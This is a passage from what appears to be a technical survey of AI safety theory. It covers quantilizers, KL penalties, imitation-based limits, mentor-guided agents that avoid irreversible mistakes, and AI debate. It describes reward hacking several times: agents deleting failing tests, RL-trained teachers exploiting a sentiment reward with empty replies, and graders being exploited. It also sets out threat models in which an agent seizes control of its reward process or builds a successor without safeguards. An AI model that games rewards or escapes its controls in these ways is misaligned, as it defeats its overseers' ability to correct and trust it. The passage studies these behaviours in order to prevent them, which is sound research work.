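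Discarding the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's for any cost that is never negative, even if nobody knows what the cost is. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, which it reaches if every catastrophic action is in the top 1 percent. MIRI reports that no other strategy with the same limit on costs does better at the goal.

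The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, so it compounds when the system chooses repeatedly. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps in a row, each of which the base policy would take 1 percent of the time. The base policy would complete the sequence one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranks each of these steps highest would complete it every time. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the developer then has to sample and rank entire plans.

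The base policy's average can also hide losses if the goal leaves out benefits as well as costs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee disappears if these hidden benefits have no upper limit. For example, if half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100, the average is zero, but the top 1 percent could all be costly. Carey also ran early experiments on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation on all three tasks, but clearly better than plain imitation on only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the only task where the guarantee applied.

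### KL penalties

For language models, developers more often limit the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from the base policy. For a new policy P and a base policy B, it is

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/B(a))

where the sum is over all actions a. This is the average evidence, in nats, that an observer of P's actions would gain that they came from P and not from B. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if P ever does something that B never does. The order matters, since KL(P‖B) and KL(B‖P) can be very different.

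A 0.01-quantilizer makes every action it can take 100 times as likely, so its divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a limit of 4.6 nats is a much weaker protection than the quantilizer's own. It restricts an average of logarithms, so a policy can spend the whole allowance on one bad outcome and otherwise behave like the base policy. To raise the chance of an outcome from p to r in this way takes r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) nats. For a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, that gives:

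| Limit on KL divergence | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 4.6 nats | 38% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% |

Developers usually apply a *KL penalty* instead of a fixed limit, training the model to maximise its predicted reward minus λ times the divergence. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives that the best policy then follows the formula used for the coding agent in the section on reward models, with β = 1/λ. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, their relative probability under the new policy depends only on their predicted rewards. Suppose two such outputs are equally good, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5 and scores the other correctly. With λ = 0.1, the overrated output becomes e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

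The penalty became standard in RLHF as protection against *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend. But some newer models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, don't use it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

All of these limits are relative to the base policy. Developers train a language model's base policy to predict text that people wrote, so it imitates people imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* whether an agent that stays close to such a policy also stays close to the people the policy imitates.

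Their Proposition 1 shows with a coin that it may not. Take any ε between 0 and 1. The trusted person T never chooses heads. The imitator B chooses heads with probability ε/2, and so does the proposed agent P. Then:

- KL(P‖B) = 0, because the two policies are identical;
- KL(T‖B) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε;
- KL(P‖T) is infinite, because P sometimes does what T never does.

An agent and a person can both be within ε of an imitator in KL divergence, for any positive ε, while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Training an imitator B to predict a person T reduces KL(T‖B), which heavily penalises leaving out things the person does but barely penalises adding things the person never does. If the person never deletes a failing test and the imitator does so 1 percent of the time, the imitator's divergence is only 0.01 nats, which looks excellent. An agent that always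 deletes the failing test is then only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

Theorem 1 shows that more data need not drive that 1 percent to zero in new situations, even for an ideal imitator. The imitator in the theorem is *Solomonoff induction*, a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs that make predictions, with a prior of 2^−n for a program n bits long. It observes the actions of trusted people and predicts what they would do next. The agent maximises a utility function U, with values between 0 and 1, under a limit on its divergence from the imitator.

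Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let v be any expected utility short of the maximum. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises something. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any program s in the mixture. Build a second program, s′, that copies s until E happens and from then on searches for a policy with an expected utility above v and follows it.
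2. Beyond the code of s, s′ needs a description of E, a description of U, a number that tells the search when to stop, and a few fixed instructions. The stopping number is v times the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. If all of this takes at most Δ bits, the prior of s′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of s.
3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions. No amount of data can separate them, so their posteriors keep the same ratio.
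4. The same is true of every program in the mixture. When E first happens, programs that switch to the high-utility policy therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits.

Step 5 is the inequality from the start of this section, M(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x). It guarantees that a mixture is never much worse than any of its hypotheses, but it also prevents the mixture from ruling out a simple hypothesis that the data haven't contradicted.

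The paper states the bound as [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · M(history))]/log 2, where d covers the fixed instructions and the bracketed sum is Δ. The proof gives Δ bits, which is Δ × ln 2, or 0.69Δ nats. If the logarithm is natural, the printed formula gives 1.44Δ instead, which is still a true bound but about twice as large as necessary. For Δ = 100, the proof gives 69 nats and the printed formula gives 144.

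The bound covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime. An agent that takes a million actions and diverges by 69 nats in total diverges by 0.00007 nats per action on average, which would look negligible in a training log. The agent can also imitate the base policy until E happens, adding no divergence, and then use the entire allowance.

More data helps only by including more of the simple events. This helps little because, by Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some future time steps are always simple to describe. For example, "step number 10^100" is far off but takes only a few symbols to write down.

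The claim that the high-utility policy is harmful comes from other work, not from the theorem. Researchers have argued there that a capable agent with an imperfect reward could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward process. Cohen and colleagues also concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, since no computer can run it. But they argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. A narrower class of hypotheses might leave out the switching programs, but it might also leave out the true hypothesis.

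They considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the measure that bounds the damage to conformal guarantees when a distribution shifts. This would be worse, because the only actions that become more likely under such a limit are those that maximise the flawed utility, even if the base policy is the trusted person and not an imitator. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

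### Experiments with language models

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which is far weaker than today's models. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the researchers trained the teacher's side with reinforcement learning. For each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 that depended on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers built a fixed KL allowance for the whole conversation into the teacher's policy. They trained three teachers with an allowance of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

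The teachers with 20 nats learned to send empty replies. The student then usually sent an empty reply too, which counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the teachers' first few empty replies. After those, the model itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. These teachers also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. The teachers with 10 nats moved in the same direction, with moderate success.

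GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

An allowance of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model would produce it with a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teachers were more than 10 nats from real people while staying within 10 nats of the base model, as Proposition 1 allows. When conversations were twice as long and the total allowance was unchanged, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence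 per token had halved. Developers who watch only the divergence per token would therefore be misled.

The experiment supports part of the theory, because training amplified a simple pattern that the imitator hadn't ruled out. But that pattern was silence, which is simple in itself, while the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. The experiment also differs from the theorem in that no new event triggered the switch to silence.

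Two later experiments on penalty strength found that a penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking can also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader 49.8 percent of the time under the prompt it had trained with. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but mostly by preventing useful learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) used a base policy already known to be safe. Across ten random seeds and two measures of divergence, it often found no penalty strength that stopped the hacking and still let the agent improve.

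*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty made the policy much better when training used an ordinary reward model, but worse when it used a reward model designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar outputs. This suggests that the penalty had mainly been compensating for the ordinary reward model's errors.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL limit but replace the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person, chosen by the same α rule as in the Bayesian oracle. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, whereas the oracle takes the highest chance of harm in its set.

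Suppose three models of a programmer are equally plausible and the third is correct:

| | Fix the bug | Report that it can't | Delete the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Second model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Third model (true) | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Average (ordinary mixture) | 80% | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Minimum (pessimistic imitator) | 70% | 7% | 0% |

The minimum probabilities add up to 77 percent, and the pessimistic imitator asks the programmer what to do the other 23 percent of the time. An agent that deletes every test is 4.3 nats from the ordinary mixture but infinitely far from the imitator, which gives that action zero probability.

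This works whenever the true model is in the set. The pessimistic imitator then never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore also applies to its divergence from the person, which is the step that Proposition 1 showed was missing. Cohen and colleagues describe this as changing the principle from not doing anything "I would never do" to not doing anything "I might never do".

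Like the Bayesian oracle, the repair requires that the truth have a positive prior and that α be small compared with that prior. It also needs a person who can answer questions. In a toy problem with about half a million models of a travel agent, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Other problems may require far more questions. If the models disagree widely, there may be no policy within the limit, and the agent then has to stop. An agent that can't do anything a person might never do will also miss some of the best superhuman strategies.

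The largest drawback of the pessimistic imitator is that nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic class of models, or how to approximate it reliably, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might stand in for the set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility.

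*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method of this kind that developers can run. The method picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After a set number of rejections, it declines to answer. With the three models in the table, none of the accepted answers delete a test when s = 1, and about 0.6 percent do when s = 2.

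The method's risk is competitive with that of the safest s models in the collection, so the guarantee is again relative. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes the setting as one where safe models outnumber unsafe ones. A safe majority may be hard to ensure if developers train all the models on similar data, because one gap in the data could make most of them unsafe in the same way.

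## Learning from a mentor when some mistakes cannot be undone

The pessimistic imitator asks a person what to do when its models' predictions differ. Asking for help is most valuable when a mistake would be final, because an ordinary regret bound barely protects against such mistakes. Over T steps, a regret bound of √T allows an average regret of 1/√T per step, which shrinks to zero as T grows. For 10,000 steps, the allowed average is 0.01. If the loss is the chance of a catastrophe, an agent that takes a 1 percent risk at every step meets the bound, but its chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44. Over a million steps, the bound allows an average risk of only 0.1 percent, but the chance of survival drops below 10^−434.

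To survive 10,000 steps with 99 percent probability, the agent would have to keep its average risk per step to about one in a million. So the total risk has to be small, and an average that tends to zero doesn't ensure that.

### Why an agent can't find the traps by itself

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one world, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every round, while action *b* leads to a *trap*, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe first move, and its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds *T* in at least one of the two worlds.

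Many theorems avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that someone resets the agent after each episode. Others compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state, much as external regret does. An agent in a trap counts as optimal by that standard, since no policy could do better from there.

Even this lenient standard is dangerous for an agent that must meet it in every possible world, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. They prove that such an agent must try every computable course of action, for any number of steps, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The argument is by contradiction:

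1. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after n attempts.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that attempt n + 1 would bring the highest possible reward for ever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it never makes that attempt in the second world either.
4. In the second world it therefore keeps falling short of the best available reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

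The proof assumes that the real world never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could safely stop exploring. It follows that any event the agent has a real chance of causing will eventually happen, including its own destruction, unless the agent loses the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

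Mentee is a proposed agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from a handover, the more likely it is to make one. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of a handover goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

### Products and sums

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove bounds that come with rates. At each step the agent sees an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or queries the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes payoffs, because in real life we see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

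Write m(x) for the mentor's action. The *mentor-relative regret* is

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

where Π multiplies over all T steps. This is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's, with both scored on the same inputs.

If the payoff at each step is the chance of surviving that step, the chance of surviving every step is the product of the payoffs, and two agents with the same total payoff can have very different chances of survival. Suppose one agent has a payoff of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, and another has a payoff of 1 at 99 steps and 0 at the remaining one. Each agent's payoffs add up to 99, but the first agent survives all 100 steps 37 percent of the time and the second never does.

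The sum becomes informative once the total shortfall is small. The gap between two products of numbers from 0 to 1 is at most the sum of the gaps between their factors, so a total shortfall of 0.01 lowers the chance of survival by at most one percentage point. With a total shortfall of 1, disaster can still be guaranteed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ask for *subconstant* regret, meaning that the total shortfall goes to zero as T grows. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful at each step of a longer run.

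They also need advice to carry over from one input to another. Their assumption, *local generalization*, is that for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Doing what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as following the mentor's advice on the present one.

### An agent that seldom asks

These assumptions aren't enough on their own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

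In the proof, inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and the adversary divides this interval into equal sections. Each section has its own correct action out of two, and the learner can't use a query in one section to learn about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where local generalization limits the risk to L/2 divided by the number of sections.

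Suppose L is 1, the run lasts a million steps, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. With 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 never receive a query, so the agent guesses at about 900,000 steps and is wrong at about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to 11.25, so the agent survives about one time in 77,000. The adversary has to choose the number of sections carefully, because with a million sections each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that guessed at every step would survive about 88 percent of the time.

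### A learnable mentor

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern at all. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where no mistake is fatal. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.
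- The class has finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible way. In this case, the inputs must also be *smooth*, meaning that the adversary can't concentrate them too heavily in any small region.

The algorithm adds a test for unfamiliar inputs to exponential weights:

1. Run exponential weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class. Query the mentor with a small fixed probability at each step, and update the weights only after these queries.
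2. At the other steps, see which action the selected policy proposes. Among the stored inputs for which the mentor chose that action, find the nearest.
3. If it is further away than a set threshold, query the mentor, follow the answer and store it. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. With one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and L = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total regret is about 0.01. On a longer run the agent makes more mistakes, but the risk of each one falls faster than their number rises, so the total regret goes to zero. The share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor also goes to zero.

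The regret and the query rate approach zero slowly. With n dimensions and T steps, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the query rate as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The one-dimensional agent queries the mentor at about 10 percent of the million steps. With ten dimensions, the formulas give a regret of 0.52 and queries at 72 percent of steps, and the agent would need about 10^42 steps to match the one-dimensional figures.

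### When actions change what happens next

Scoring the agent and the mentor on the same inputs doesn't penalize the agent for steering into a region where even the mentor would do badly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove this weakness in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They use a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. There may be infinitely many states, some moves can't be reversed, and nobody resets the agent.

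The mentor and the agent start from the same state, and each then follows its own path. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward on its path minus the agent's on its path. Like policy regret, this evaluates the mentor in the world that the mentor's actions would have produced. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 for ever and the agent falls into a trap that gives 0, the regret is T − 1.

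The same algorithm works here with slightly different settings. Local generalization now applies to the next state, so following the mentor's advice from a similar state only slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next states. The sum of these changes limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's, and drifting can lose at most the reward of the whole run. The regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the summed catastrophe regret. Since the catastrophe regret goes to zero, the regret in reward grows more slowly than T.

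With one dimension, both regret and the number of queries grow as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 over a million steps. If the mentor would have earned 1 at every step, the agent can have at most about a 3 percent chance of falling into a trap at the start. With ten dimensions, that chance can be as high as about 53 percent.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. Approximating the class of policies also takes a lot of computation. They suggest an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

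### An advisor who is safe but rarely right

In Kosoy's earlier work, the agent can delegate any action to an advisor. Her regret bound compares the agent with the optimal policy, a higher standard than the advisor's own performance. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small probability of taking an optimal one. If every action is safe, an advisor who chooses at random meets both requirements.

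The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and discards any whose probability falls too low. It draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor.

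The agent values each round's reward at γ times the reward of the round before, where γ is the *discount factor*. Its horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many rounds ahead it looks. The regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4), but the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, the bound includes a factor of about 32, so even if every other factor were 1, it would guarantee 90 percent of the optimal reward only once the horizon reached ten billion rounds. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

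### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) allows far more general environments. Its agent uses a Bayesian mixture over all computable environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture also includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from trying a novel scheme but, as far as it knows, could lose a great deal.

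The agent normally takes whichever action maximises its expected discounted reward, which we can call its *value*. On this scale, a reward of −L for ever has a value of −L. A mentor takes over in two cases:

- If the agent's best available value falls to −1 or below, any of the mentors takes the next action.
- At random times, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer stretch so that the agent can learn. These stretches slowly lengthen as they become rarer.

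Ebtekar and Cohen describe their capability result as sublinear regret against the best mentor, but they sum an unusual quantity. The shortfall at each step is the value of handing over permanently to the best mentor, given the history so far, minus the agent's own value from the same history, or zero if the agent's value is higher. The theorem shows that the expected sum of the *squares* of these shortfalls grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T. The unsquared shortfalls can then add up to about T^(5/6), ignoring the logarithm, so their average still goes to zero.

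Both values start from the agent's own history, so if the agent has already fallen into a trap that no mentor could escape, its shortfall is zero from then on. Plaut and colleagues criticise this kind of comparison in earlier work on mentor-guided agents, including Mentee.

The safety result has to cover what the comparison leaves out. It applies to any event E that a program can recognise. K(E) is again the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E.

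1. The mixture contains switching worlds, which work like the switching programs in the previous section but give a reward of −L for ever once E happens. Until then, they keep a share w of the total weight that is at least about 2^(−K(E)), reduced by a constant factor.
2. If an action would cause E, the agent's value after taking it is therefore at most 1 − (L + 1)w. This is −1 or below if w is at least 2/(L + 1).
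3. The agent acts for itself only when its best value is above −1, so it never chooses that action.

If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent will never cause E before a mentor does. The same open-mindedness that weakened the KL limit makes this agent cautious, because here the switch leads to a penalty.

Making the agent more cautious delays its capability guarantee. A penalty of L = 1,000 covers only events whose switching worlds hold at least 0.2 percent of the weight, which leaves about nine bits for the event and the overhead together. The capability bound limits the sum of squared shortfalls, which can never exceed T anyway, and one term in the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 1,000, that term alone exceeds T until about 2 × 10^20 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing before then. To cover an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 2^100, which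 raises the delay to about 10^183 steps. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might learn much faster, but nobody can run this agent because its mixture is uncomputable.

### What the agent inherits from its mentor

The product guarantee can be empty if the mentor makes mistakes. Suppose the mentor has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The probability that the mentor avoids catastrophe over 10,000 steps is about 0.000045, so no agent's regret can exceed that, even if the agent causes a catastrophe immediately. The summed version still limits the agent somewhat, because the agent's risks can add up to only slightly more than the mentor's total of 10. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

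Kosoy's agent is more vulnerable to a single advisor error. Once it has seen the advisor take an action in some state, it treats that action as safe there, so it could repeat an action that might have been disastrous but happened not to be. Golden Handcuffs can tolerate more mentor errors if L is larger than necessary. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, the formula in the safety result implies that the agent will not cause the event on its own initiative until mentors have caused it at least 36 times.

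All of these agents turn to the mentor in unfamiliar situations, which may be just as unfamiliar to the mentor. The mentor's good record on familiar cases is then weak evidence about its answers in unfamiliar ones, which matter most. In the two Plaut papers, the mentor has an answer for every input, and following it adds no regret at that step even if the answer is a guess. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor also inherits a situation that other policies have created, and may be unable to keep it safe. For instance, the agent might have built a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original agent would be powerless to stop the successor.

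An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow an existing policy, whose losses have no limit, or abstain for a reward of zero. Their algorithm experiments only near familiar inputs and achieves sublinear regret when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. But no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is far from the familiar ones. In their proof, 10,000 inputs are all 10,000 away from the familiar point. With L = 1, abstaining throughout could forfeit a total reward of 10,000, while acting even once could lose 9,999.

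Harm that is hard to describe causes different problems for these guarantees. For Golden Handcuffs, the necessary penalty doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the harm. "The agent has switched off its own logging" might be short enough to cover, but "the agent has gradually made its users dependent on it" probably isn't. Local generalization doesn't need a description of harm, but it assumes that similar cases carry similar risks. Two computer commands can differ by one character, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other a whole disk. The assumption can still hold if the commands are far apart in some representation, but the agent's distance test then has to reflect that difference.

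Adding mentors can strengthen the Golden Handcuffs capability result but weaken the safety result. The capability result compares the agent with the best mentor, so adding mentors can only raise the standard. The safety result protects only against events that every mentor avoids. If two mentors would never delete a backup and a third would, the third may do so whenever it is in control, and after enough repetitions the agent may do the same. "Best" also means best at earning reward, so a mentor that exploits a flaw in the reward could set the standard for capability.

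The Plaut papers assume one mentor with one fixed policy. A company that answers queries with a rota of reviewers who disagree doesn't fit that assumption, and the class may contain no policy that matches all their answers. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a learner pays for experts' answers and learns how to correct them instead of adopting one. The paper's regret bound compares the learner with an oracle for the best corrections, and includes both poor choices of query and prediction errors made while learning. That standard is sensible for disagreements among experts when early errors are tolerable.

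## Debate between unlimited debaters, and the problem of obfuscated arguments

A mentor has to know the right action, which is a lot to ask when the AI system is more capable than the mentor. In *AI debate*, a person only has to decide which of two AI systems argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for training systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check unaided. The game works as follows:

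1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A *judge*, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the debate and picks the winner.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

After training, developers can use the opening answer and skip the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

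Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, there are 1,000 possible destinations, and the judge can compare any two of them. Alice names one, Bob names another, and the judge picks the better. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only safe choice is the best one. The judge makes one comparison instead of 999. If that comparison is difficult, the debate continues. For example, if Bob names Bali, Alice might reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob might answer that an express passport takes only two weeks.

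### How far a fast judge can reach

Alice can be sure of winning the holiday debate if there is a destination such that, for every alternative Bob might name, the judge prefers hers. Longer debates add further layers of "there is" and "for every". To find out how much this helps, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that for a question of n bits, it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³.

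| Moves | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the judge accepts the question directly | P |
| 1 | there is an x that the judge accepts | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … the judge accepts | PSPACE |

*PSPACE* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time can be very long, because a memory of 1,000 bits can pass through 2^1,000 different states. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer in polynomially many moves.

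Their example of counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20, or 1,048,576. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, where the true counts are 43,390 and 38,635. Her two figures have to add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until one number is left after 20 rounds. Alice is wrong about whether that number is prime. The judge only has to add and subtract, and to test one number.

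The same halving works for any computation in PSPACE. Alice states what the computer's memory will contain halfway through the run, Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until only one step is in dispute. A run of 2^1,000 steps takes 1,000 rounds. Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies, since they don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

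### Checking one gate in a million

The judge in that theorem may still have to read the whole debate. With *cross-examination*, the judge reads much less, because one debater writes down every step of a computation and the other points to a single wrong step.

Suppose a circuit has four gates and four inputs, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1. Alice argues that its output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

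| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a OR b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | c AND d | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | b OR gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (output) | gate 1 AND gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Three of Alice's values are false, but her values for gates 3 and 4 follow from the values she gave for their inputs. Only her value for gate 2 does not follow from its inputs, so Bob points to that gate. The judge reads the two bits that identify the gate, Alice's value for it, and the inputs c and d. These five bits are enough to see that Alice is wrong.

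Bob can always find such a gate if he can work through the circuit himself. At the first gate where Alice's value differs from his, her inputs are still correct, so the gate must break its rule. If Alice is honest, no gate does, and Bob has nothing to point to. (If she writes 1 for the output gate, she has conceded, and Bob points to that.)

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. For a circuit with s gates, the method above gives at most

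log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates (2^20), the judge has to read at most 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds one more. Alice still has to write about a million bits, but the measure counts only the bits the judge reads.

Their main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*. This is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The proof has two directions:

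- Any PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, whose own calculation is a circuit of polynomial size. Alice writes out every gate of the judge's calculation, Bob points to one, and a new judge checks only that gate.
- A judge who reads a × log₂(n) bits can reach fewer than n^a different places, whatever the answers along the way. The debaters can leave out the rounds that the judge never looks at, and the judge's rule fits into a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint.

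By the same counting, any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the input needs at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. The exact number also depends on how complicated the original judge's calculation is. If it takes n² gates, the bound for a million-bit question is 43 bits.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that answers a small yes-or-no question in one step without revealing how, because the debaters can't write out a human judge as a circuit. The debaters can query this *human-judgement oracle* too, but their queries stand for predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's queries take up a person's time.

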